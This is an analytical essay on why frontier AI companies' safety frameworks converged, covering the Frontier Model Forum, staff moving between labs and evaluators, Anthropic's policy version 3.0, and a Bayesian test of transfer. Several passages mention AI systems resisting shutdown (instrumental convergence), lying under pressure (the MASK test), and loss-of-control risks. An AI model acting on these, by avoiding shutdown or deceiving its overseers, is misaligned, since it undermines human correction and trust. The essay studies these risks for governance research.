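DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis about trade associations predicts that the Forum's members will have more similar frameworks than companies whose managers don't take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before the Forum issued any paper on the subject, so those papers cannot explain the similarities between their first versions. Private conversations within the Forum could explain them, because all three companies were founding members.

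Joining the Forum does not seem to have made companies write frameworks any sooner. Microsoft had been a member for eighteen months when it published its first framework, and Amazon and Meta published theirs in the same month, which was also when the commitments the companies had made in Seoul fell due. If the Forum had an effect, it was probably on the contents of the frameworks.

The best comparison of Forum members with non-members comes from the seven companies that published their first frameworks in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were members, and G42, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA were not. All seven could read the Forum's November paper, but only the members had taken part in the discussions behind it. The members' frameworks contain more of METR's common elements than those of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA, but not more than G42's. METR advised G42, so the company may have received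 directly what members got through the Forum.

The Forum also admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Such companies are likely to have more safety staff, more lawyers and more attention from governments than Cohere has. Any of these could lead to a fuller framework, even without the Forum's workshops.

### The criticism of industry standards

Member companies fund the Forum, and it describes their practices as best practice, so it may end up approving whatever they already do. The biological threshold and the Forum's recommendation on halting give this criticism some support. The Forum recommended that a company commit to "pause development or deployment to the public" if the remaining risk is too high. Because of the "or", a company with no condition for halting development, such as Amazon, can follow the recommendation. The words "to the public" also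 exclude internal use, where a model that automates AI research would probably do much of its work.

The Forum also considered resolving the disagreement over baselines by having each developer keep its safeguards as strict as the current standard among developers and share enough information for others to check. This would stop any one company's safeguards from falling behind the rest. But it would give no company a reason to tighten its safeguards first, and if standards loosened across the industry, each company could loosen its own safeguards and still keep its promise.

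On the other hand, members sometimes agreed to more than they delivered. In November 2024 they agreed that a framework should include reasons for where its thresholds are set, but Ziosi and colleagues later found that companies often gave no such reasons. The Forum's text was stricter here than its members' practice, which does not fit the criticism very well, although a recommendation that members can ignore commits them to little.

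The Forum argued for common standards because it doubted that companies could sustain a strict, fixed baseline without industry-wide or international ones. A developer that keeps its baseline while others loosen theirs may fall behind. Shared terms also let outsiders compare developers. Both arguments are sound, but they don't show that the companies should write the standards.

Critics of self-regulation mostly accept that it has some use. Steele (2026), in the Roosevelt Institute essay *Financial Crises Teach Us ...*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, takes a similar view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, calling for enforceable standards and independent oversight.

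In September 2026 three of the Forum's members (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) were preparing a stronger body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They hoped to launch it by early 2027 and modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

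A Chinese news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), adds that the authority would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into specific standards and decide who is qualified to audit them. Deciding who may practise is part of what DiMaggio and Powell meant by professionalisation. But companies that needed the authority's approval would also be under pressure to comply, so its influence would no longer be purely professional. Three of the authority's founders have already helped to agree the Forum's papers, which would be a convenient first draft of the standards.

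Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, a company outside the Forum, objected before the plan was complete. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asks who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these developers and has a much thinner framework, and strict common standards would burden it more than Google. But a smaller developer that had no part in the drafting could be judged by thresholds that its largest rivals had written to fit their own models.

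## Staff who move between labs, evaluators and governments

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, wrote *AI Safety via Debate*, a proposal for checking AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. In 2024 Irving led research at the British AI safety institute, Christiano was head of AI safety at its American counterpart, and Amodei ran Anthropic. The three organizations could have developed similar ideas about dangerous models without reading one another's documents.

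DiMaggio and Powell would have attributed the spread of these templates to a shared profession. But former colleagues who trust one another could have much the same effect even if they don't share a profession.

### Is AI safety a profession?

By DiMaggio and Powell's standard, AI safety is at best partly a profession. Its members agree on some methods, such as testing for uplift against a baseline, and governments often defer to them. But they cannot decide who may practise. The field requires no licence or degree, a company can appoint anyone as head of safety, and no professional body can expel someone who does the job badly.

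People who work in AI safety share something like a professional education. Newcomers often start in programmes such as MATS, in Berkeley, which pairs them for a few months with mentors from developers, evaluators and safety institutes. BlueDot Impact teaches larger numbers online, in courses that grew out of an alignment curriculum by Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Many people who have never met have therefore read the same papers. They also discuss new work on the same websites, mainly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where employees of rival companies argue with each other in the comments.

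Much of the money also comes from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has funded MATS, GovAI and RAND's work on AI policy. Its grants affect which kinds of safety work offer a career, so it can have an influence without telling anyone what to write.

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues analysed this network's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists (who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources), had merged into a single community that both recruits members and produces knowledge. Its members have since spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, and the researchers believe this ensures that the community will keep influencing debate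 about AI.

That is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by a professional network. But the study examined how the community forms its beliefs, not how anyone drafts a safety framework. It also focused on places where members are easy to observe, so its findings probably apply less to security engineers who never post online.

*Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some evidence that safety specialists have their own body of knowledge. Only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Someone who had taken an introductory safety course would almost certainly know the term. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that working in AI does not by itself teach people what safety staff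 know.

One objection is that this describes a social movement rather than a profession. Many people entered the field because they feared a catastrophe, and some would leave their jobs if they thought the work made one more likely. I don't think this matters much for how templates spread, since a movement can also teach its members what a good policy looks like. It matters more for how long agreement lasts, because people who worry about AI disagree bitterly over whether to work at the companies at all, and disputes of that kind are rare in professions such as accountancy.

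The objection that the field is a small circle of acquaintances is harder to answer. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. Christiano and Karnofsky went on to help METR develop the RSP, which Anthropic was the first company to adopt.

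The group has grown since then, but the same people still appear in different roles. The seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 included David Krueger, a founding research director of the British institute, and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation Encode was one of the groups behind California's SB 53.

If AI safety is a profession, replacing the person who drafts a framework should make little difference, because the successor would have learned the same standards. The choice of drafter should matter much more if the field is a circle of acquaintances.

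### What a mover brings that a document does not

Kraatz and Moore (2002) studied a comparable spread of professional programmes, such as business, among American liberal arts colleges. They examined whether presidents who came from elsewhere brought the change with them. They argued that a new leader can do this by passing on knowledge, bringing different assumptions, or caring less about the college's old values. The effect depended on the president's background and on the college.

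The most useful knowledge about a safety framework is probably the reasoning behind its clauses. A published policy contains the rules its drafters chose, but it seldom lists the alternatives they rejected or identifies the promises they thought they might never have to keep. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception that let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Most readers took the policy as a firm promise to pause, but someone who had been in the discussions would have known how much weight its designers placed on exceptions.

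Staff who move also know which rules work badly. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it could not confidently predict whether a model would stay within the required safety buffer. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush. Google DeepMind had adopted a three-month interval in May 2024, when outsiders could read Anthropic's rule but not yet its account of the problems. A recruit from Anthropic's testing team might have advised Google DeepMind against the three-month interval.

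Recruits can do little to spread a template unless their new employer lets them help write its safety framework. Most people who change jobs in this field are researchers, and their managers may never show them a draft. California law makes most agreements not to join a competitor unenforceable, so staff can move easily between the companies based there. They may not take confidential documents or trade secrets with them, but they can take their opinions about what a good policy should contain.

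### Karnofsky and the third version of Anthropic's policy

Karnofsky's career is the best-documented case. In 2023 he helped METR develop its RSP proposal and pitch it. About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it, and in January 2025 he joined full-time to work mainly on the policy. By February he was pressing for a rewrite. He led the development of version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the template he had helped design before joining Anthropic, the first company to use it.

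Karnofsky has written that his aims in 2023 were to give companies a reason to prepare safeguards urgently, try out practices that regulators might later require, and build agreement about the risks. He says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a central aim.

METR's exception for dangerous competitors partly supports this. But METR also suggested that a policy might commit a company to an indefinite pause if its models could cause human extinction. People had good reason to think that pausing was the point. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described Anthropic's policy as a pledge to stop building its models if it could no longer ensure that they were safe.

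Karnofsky thinks the first design's basic mistake was to start from what would make the risk low instead of what a company could achieve. He had assumed companies would object to anything impossible. In practice, Anthropic's commitments came to look fixed and were very hard to revise. The upper levels of the policy implied protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models needing such protection might well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready by then without halting development, perhaps for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

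The design had also assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, even after a randomised trial, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone and expects companies to be in it for a long time. A company that stopped work in the grey zone would bear the full losses of stopping but probably wouldn't persuade any government that there was an emergency.

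Karnofsky's most worrying point is that Anthropic staff were under pressure to conclude that a model had not crossed one of the upper thresholds, because declaring that it had would have called for a very expensive slowdown under the company's own policy. He doesn't believe they made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

Anthropic's records partly support this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic abolished the rule just as it was about to apply. Karnofsky had wanted the rewrite for a year, so a last-minute wish to avoid the rule is less likely to have been the motive, although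 the rewrite did have that effect.

He credits the old policy with much of Anthropic's progress against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. That progress needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He is less sure about the policy's effect on security. It led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems, and he worries that more ordinary security work suffered.

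The table compares the old policy with version 3.0, mostly as GovAI describes them.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | An implied promise to pause, with an exception for careless competitors | No such promise; strict measures become recommendations for the whole industry |
| Future safeguards | Safety levels set out two steps ahead | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that are "ambitious but achievable" and not binding |
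| Account of risk | A case that the model is below a threshold, or that safeguards meet the required standard | Regular Risk Reports on the overall level of risk, including some models in internal use only |
| Automated research | Separate thresholds for replacing entry-level researchers and for dramatic acceleration | One threshold, at two years of progress in one |
| Competitors | Start with strong safeguards and lower them if others lack them | Start with weaker promises and strengthen them if others do, or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

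METR's exception came with conditions, including that the company first push hard for regulation, and some of them remain in the new policy. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by what its competitors are doing, the Risk Report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Ordinary staff can read an unredacted copy. If the company proceeds with a high-risk model, it must also explain what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

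The admission that the company's scaling is no longer safe, which METR had asked for, is gone. Karnofsky says he would now tone that language down. He is an obvious way for the remaining parts to have reached Anthropic, but the company already had some of them. In its October 2024 policy, written at about the time he began advising the company, Anthropic promised to make a case for regulation to the US government if it used the policy's exception.

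The new documents are substantive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misaligned models as a series of numbered claims, each with its own evidence, followed by a list of limitations and a review by Claude itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company met its goal of building an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Outsiders can check whether the company met its deadline, but Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them.

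GovAI raised this problem of self-assessment and several others. Its researchers disliked the update at first, mainly because dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to favor it on balance because they had never thought a pause very likely and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse the change.

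Karnofsky's defence depends on a prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Events since have been more mixed than he expected. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because its Astra model might have reached a Critical threshold. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

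These pauses do not refute him. OpenAI's was short and followed a security breach as well as a threshold, and Anthropic paused releases, not development. Anthropic had also made clear in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. A company can evidently stop without having promised to, but the pauses suggest that the old commitment was useful because it let outsiders know in advance what would make the company stop, and complain if it carried on.

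### Whether other developers followed

GovAI hoped that other companies would copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but feared that they would copy only the weaker commitments. It had reason to expect some reaction, since many of these companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy.

There is little sign so far that the new documents have spread. Google DeepMind revised its framework on 17 April 2026, seven weeks after version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Its references include Anthropic's policy page, along with texts by METR, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum, so the drafters presumably knew about the change. But the revision did not introduce public reports of the same kind, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI's staff.

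Google DeepMind mostly made different changes. It added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment when a model could cause harm that is significant but not yet severe. It also strengthened its security standard for misuse risks with dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks for people with sensitive access. Seven weeks is a short time for a large company to adopt a rival's idea, so these choices are only weak evidence that Google DeepMind rejected the reports.

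Even if Google DeepMind publishes reports like Anthropic's, Anthropic's example may not be the reason. Google DeepMind's framework update (2025) had already described holistic assessments that end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. GovAI also notes that the information in Anthropic's reports overlaps with what companies must give regulators in California and the European Union. Any company that writes a confidential report for a regulator might decide to publish a version of it.

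OpenAI kept a firmer rule on releases than Anthropic did, at least on paper. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published three months after version 3.0, OpenAI says it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk enough. OpenAI can decide what is acceptable, but the rule does not depend on what its competitors do.

The weaker commitments look more like a common trend. Much of the retreat from pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute found at the leading developers came before version 3.0. OpenAI's clause on competitors was already attracting criticism ten months earlier (Fortune, 2025). *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI study of company policies, found that six developers, including Amazon and Microsoft, indicated in their frameworks that they took competitors' models into account.

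Meta's softer measure for a High rating came weeks after version 3.0, but Meta was rewriting its whole framework at the time, and a company of that size is unlikely to have started such a project in March and finished it in April.

Version 3.0's reasoning may have spread further than its documents. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. All three made their support conditional on other companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Version 3.0 likewise distinguishes between what the industry should do and what one company will promise by itself. However, executives in any competitive business could think of that argument on their own. The Future of Life Institute also pointed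 out that nobody had said what would trigger such a pause or who would decide when it ended.

### Other moves and their traces

Christiano may be the clearest example of someone who carried the template into government. In 2023 NIST, the parent agency of the American institute, published an *AI Risk Management Framework* for organisations of every kind. Christiano joined the institute in April 2024, and that July it issued draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that were much closer to METR's proposal. They asked developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for it, guard against theft, measure the risk and manage it before deployment.

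The timing fits, and nobody was better placed to bring METR's ideas into the institute. But a presidential order had already required NIST in October 2023 to write guidance on testing powerful models, and several company frameworks were public by the time the draft came out. NIST's general framework of January 2023 also already contained METR's most famous idea. It advised organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system if it posed catastrophic risks, eight months before Anthropic promised to do so.

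Irving's move is more ambiguous. He left Google DeepMind for the British institute in early 2024. That May, Google DeepMind's first framework included a level of protection based on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In August, Irving explained in an article, *Safety Cases at AISI*, why the institute was working on the same method. He could well have brought his enthusiasm for it from Google DeepMind. But British regulators have required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms for decades, so officials in London would not have needed him to introduce the idea.

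Comparing documents cannot test the influence of some staff moves. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before she founded the team that became METR, so METR has no texts from before her arrival to compare. OpenAI gave her team access to GPT-4 before its release in 2023, when very few outsiders had tested a model like that. Her old job may have helped, since personal trust would explain the access quite well, but the team's expertise might have been enough.

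Jade Leung seems to have had no influence on the first British guide. She moved from OpenAI's governance team to the British government's AI taskforce in autumn 2023, and later became chief technology officer of the institute that replaced it. The guide that the government published that October has much more in common with METR's proposal than with anything OpenAI had written. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Leung co-wrote that July, had helped to popularise the term "frontier AI", but the taskforce had put the phrase in its name before the government announced her appointment. She may have had more influence on how the institute tests models, though that is harder to see from outside.

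Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024 attracted more attention than any of these, because when he resigned he publicly complained that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety. He had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. By 2025, Anthropic had promised that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would produce a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. This promise is close to Leike's subject, but Anthropic already employed many alignment researchers when he arrived, and it hired him to lead research, not to draft the policy.

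OpenAI recruited a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in early 2026, but the hire alone does not seem to have changed OpenAI's framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published that May, uses the same description of a novice and the same 2021 baseline for biological weapons as the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The newer sections, on manipulation and loss of control, cover risks that the European Code requires developers to assess, and the definition of severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage matches California's law.

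In a new sentence, OpenAI writes that its approach draws on "the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR". This is rather surprising because in 2023 OpenAI explained why it did not want to use that name. A former Anthropic employee might have been more willing to credit METR, as might a lawyer who wanted to show regulators that the company followed recognised practice.

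The test may have come too early, because most of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had also become unclear how much control a head of preparedness would have over the new text. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July and gave its work to senior staff in other teams. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team but said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Karnofsky had been able to rewrite Anthropic's policy because it was his main job for more than a year, whereas several people at OpenAI now seem to share that work.

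## Testing the explanation against its rivals

The case that shared professionals made safety frameworks alike depends on four claims:

1. The frameworks resemble one another.
2. Carriers had contact with the people who wrote them.
3. The contact came before the shared elements appeared.
4. Legal pressure, imitation and independent problem-solving would not have produced as much resemblance on their own.

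Documents and dates can show whether the texts are alike, who met whom, and when. The claim about rival explanations is harder to test because nobody can observe what developers would have written without the shared evaluators, advisers and staff.

### How alike the frameworks are

Most frameworks cover the same dangers and rely on the same methods, such as threat modelling (working out how someone could use a model to cause harm), red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they require tests, how large a buffer they leave below a threshold, and whether they provide for deleting a model's weights or only for pausing work. Two companies could therefore run the same test and respond differently to the result.

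The companies may also be less alike in practice than their frameworks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that AI companies kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. Yet eleven of the twelve frameworks include weight security.

The frameworks also resemble each other in what they leave out. Scholars work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes can both get a line right independently. Missing provisions are the nearest equivalent in safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most near zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven developers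 scored 0% on internal audit.

Banks have had risk officers and auditors for decades, so corporate risk managers working independently would probably have included both. Their absence suggests that the drafters started from some other outline. But a company also has an obvious reason to leave out an officer who might block a launch, or a figure that critics could hold against it, so the omissions are only weak evidence that the companies didn't work independently.

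### Who had contact, and when

Evidence of contact is strongest for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and G42, which thanked their advisers by name. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI met their rivals through the Frontier Model Forum. Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere are outside the Forum and have not publicly credited an adviser, though they may have had one.

These channels overlap. During the Paris summit in February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum held an event on "Harmonizing Frameworks and Approaches" with METR's Chris Painter on the panel, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The event came too late to have much effect on that month's frameworks. But Forum members also hear from METR, so a similarity among them could come from either the Forum or METR.

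Contact came first in the clearest cases (Amazon, Meta and G42), but the shared elements are harder to date. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label, so a researcher with only the newer file could date a clause too early. METR's counts have a related problem because they describe the frameworks in force in December 2025, including OpenAI's second version and Google DeepMind's third, and some of the elements may be later additions.

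### Bayes' rule and the effect of publication

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a shared element should change anyone's mind. Let T be the hypothesis that a carrier passed an element to a company's drafters, and E the observation that their framework contains it. In odds form, the rule is:

P(T | E) / P(not T | E) = (P(T) / P(not T)) × (P(E | T) / P(E | not T))

The left side is the odds of transfer after reading the framework. The first bracket on the right is the odds before reading it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the element is if a carrier passed it on than if no carrier did.

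Suppose that before reading the framework, a researcher thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a carrier passed on a given element, or odds of 1 to 4. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Element | Chance of finding it if a carrier passed it on | Chance of finding it otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clause on updating the framework | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.26 | 21% |
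| A distinctive term that nobody has published | 60% | 1% | 60 | 15 | 94% |
| The same term after publication | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |

The update clause is almost worthless as evidence, because nearly every company would write one anyway. The unpublished term is very strong evidence, because the chance of finding it without a carrier is only 1%. Once the term is public, that chance rises to 30%, and the probability of transfer falls from 94% to 33%. Outsiders can then no longer tell whether the adviser passed the term on, even if the adviser did the same thing in both cases.

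Nearly all the matching terms in the frameworks were public before the second company used them, including Amazon's critical thresholds and Microsoft's four risk levels. One of the few exceptions is the RAND report on security, but Anthropic named it in its policy, so the source doesn't have to be inferred.

Several public matches are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because a drafter with a rival's framework open could have taken all the terms at once. Ratios can be multiplied only if the terms were adopted independently. In that case, three terms with a ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 8 and raise the probability of transfer to 67%. If the terms were taken together, the probability should stay close to 33%.

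Searching for matches also produces coincidences. Twelve frameworks make 66 pairs. If each pair of unconnected drafters had an independent 1% chance of choosing the same unusual term, a researcher who compared every pair would find at least one such match nearly half the time. A match is more convincing if the researcher predicted it from a known contact before looking.

### What each rival explanation predicts

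Pressure from the Seoul commitments best explains the timing of most frameworks. It explains their contents less well, because one company responded to the same text with a framework that has all nine of METR's elements, and another responded with one that has four. Governments may have pressed the larger companies harder, which would explain some of the difference.

When drafters follow an official text closely, its wording does show up in their framework. In its separate compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update, and Zhu notes that this follows California's law almost verbatim. Meta (2025) cites the Seoul commitments in its opening sentence and describes thresholds that "in the extreme" would restrict development or release. The Seoul text uses the same phrase for its strictest promise.

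Imitation is the most serious rival explanation, since any drafter could read the pioneers' frameworks for free. If access to the texts were all that mattered, Cohere could have copied as much as Microsoft did. Cohere copied less, so imitation alone doesn't explain why some companies wanted to copy more than others. The carrier explanation is better than imitation only where a framework contains something that no other developer had published, or where an adviser's clients share a feature that equally prominent companies lack.

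Independent problem-solving explains quite well why the frameworks cover the same broad topics. It is a poor explanation for shared arbitrary details, such as a rule to repeat tests after a fixed multiple of computing power, and for long runs of identical words.

### METR's elements, company by company

Adding up METR's table by company gives a rough test of whether contact mattered.

| Developer | Elements out of nine | Member of the Frontier Model Forum |
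|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | 9 each | Yes |
| G42 | 9 | No |
| Amazon | 8 | Yes |
| Magic | 7 | No |
| xAI | 6 | No |
| Naver, NVIDIA | 5 each | No |
| Cohere | 4 | No |

The frameworks of the six Frontier Model Forum members have 8.8 of the nine elements on average, and those of the six other developers have 6.0. The Forum had the same members when METR counted the elements as it did in May 2024. Three of the elements appear in all twelve frameworks, so the contrast is sharper for the remaining six elements, of which members' frameworks have 5.8 on average and non-members' have 3.0.

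The comparison favours the members because METR drew its list from the frameworks of three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leaving those three out lowers the members' average only slightly, to 8.7, but the list still favours frameworks like theirs.

Comparing only the seven companies that published in February 2025 removes differences in timing. The three members, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, average 8.7, while the four non-members, G42, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA, average 6.0. The gap is large, but the groups are very small. Assigning membership to three of the seven companies at random would produce a gap at least as large in 4 of the 35 possible combinations, or about one in nine.

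Members also differ from non-members in size and in the kind of model they build. For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A company with such a model has more reason to worry about weapons and automated research than one selling business software.

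Another problem is that the Frontier Model Forum requires applicants to have safety reviews that can stop a deployment. This requirement is close to one of METR's nine elements, so the Forum partly selects its members for the quality that the comparison measures.

A comparison between members and non-members will also understate the Forum's effect if the Forum's work reaches outsiders. xAI is not a member, but it uses SecureBio's virology test, which the AI Safety Fund supported. The Forum's founders and several philanthropies paid for that fund.

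Moving G42 into the first group would make the averages 8.9 and 5.4. This would not be arbitrary, because G42's advisers, whom it announced publicly, gave it much of what members get from the Forum. But nobody would have thought of the move without first seeing G42's score.

### Companies that test the explanation

G42, a non-member with two known advisers and all nine elements, is the best single piece of evidence for the influence of carriers. But METR both helped write G42's framework and wrote the list of elements, so G42 would probably have scored high even if the advice had been poor. G42 also had little in place that a new outline would have disrupted. Its implementation plan allowed six months to set up governance structures and define capabilities, so the nine elements partly describe what G42 intended to do. G42 may also have taken ideas from Microsoft, a Forum member that invested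 $1.5 billion in it in 2024 and placed Microsoft's president on its board.

SaferAI's work also reached NVIDIA, but through a published paper. NVIDIA gives each model a risk score, which determines the level of approval it needs. An MR5 model needs a detailed assessment approved by an independent committee, while the head of a business unit can approve the assessment for an MR4 model. The footnotes cite a SaferAI paper on rating developers' risk management and a paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues. NVIDIA's framework has five of METR's elements and G42's has nine, which might suggest that working directly with an adviser influences a framework more than reading a paper does.

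However, NVIDIA is mainly a chip company, and it tied its risk scores to principles for trustworthy AI that it already had. Research by Shipilov and colleagues, described by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, found that organisations tend to adopt practices related to ones they have adopted before. NVIDIA might have published much the same framework even if it had hired G42's advisers. The count also doesn't show that METR credits NVIDIA with a condition for halting development, which Amazon lacks.

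Cohere's product explains most of what is unusual about its framework. Cohere offers private deployments, which customers run on their own systems and where it has no access to their data (Cohere, 2025). It can't monitor these deployments for a customer who is trying to make a weapon, so much of what other developers' frameworks contain would be of little use. Cohere said that the framework reflected its focus on "real-world risks" and the needs of business customers. Cohere also has no known adviser, which fits the carrier explanation but adds little, because the product is already a sufficient explanation.

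Meta had plenty of contact but chose a different design. It knew that other companies defined thresholds by capability, but preferred to start from catastrophic outcomes, arguing that a capability can serve good or bad ends while the outcomes worth preventing change slowly. An outcome was in scope only if it was plausible, catastrophic, not possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios leading to such an outcome.

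This design suited Meta, which intended to keep releasing model weights, because a model that only matches what other tools offer does not uniquely enable anything. Professional contact may have much less influence on decisions that affect a company's business model than on its choice of terms.

METR nevertheless counts Meta's framework as having capability thresholds, and so gives it nine out of nine. This measure treats Meta's design and Google DeepMind's as the same, so it is too coarse to capture the most important way Meta's framework differs from the others.

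Meta moved closer to its rivals in April 2026, when it announced a revision in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta kept its outcomes but replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", which covers more models. It also promised "preparedness reports", a term that recalls OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. More strikingly, it wrote that some dangers need further "research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". OpenAI had used the same ten words in the same order a year earlier, about capabilities that it was not yet ready to track. Meta's drafters had very probably read OpenAI's framework, or worked with someone who had. Since the text was public, imitation explains the match at least as well as a carrier does. (Meta renamed the document again in October 2026, as the *Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework*, which Singhal cites.)

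Working with an evaluator seems to have made xAI's framework less like the others. Most developers assess what a model could help someone do. xAI instead limits how often its model gives a forbidden answer to the questions xAI wrote with SecureBio, so a very capable model passes if it reliably refuses. For loss of control, xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. METR names only Magic as relying on benchmarks to a similar degree.

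SecureBio contributed knowledge of biology, and xAI probably decided on its own to turn the result into a pass mark. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study by Jonsson and Regnér in which the spread of a practice left competing firms less alike, because professional groups were stronger in some firms than in others. Something similar may have happened at xAI if it had fewer safety specialists to argue for the usual design. Checking this would require staffing figures from 2025.

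### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The published frameworks alone probably can't settle the question, but drafts and letters might, because they would show what material a company's drafters had when a clause first appeared.

| What a researcher might find | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| An early draft with wording that another company had not yet published | A carrier |
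| An adviser's email proposing a clause, dated before the draft that contains it | A carrier |
| A draft with passages pasted from a rival's public framework | Imitation |
| A clause that first appears after a letter from a ministry or a new draft of a law | Pressure |
| Notes from an internal workshop that reached the same threshold before any outside contact | Independent problem-solving |

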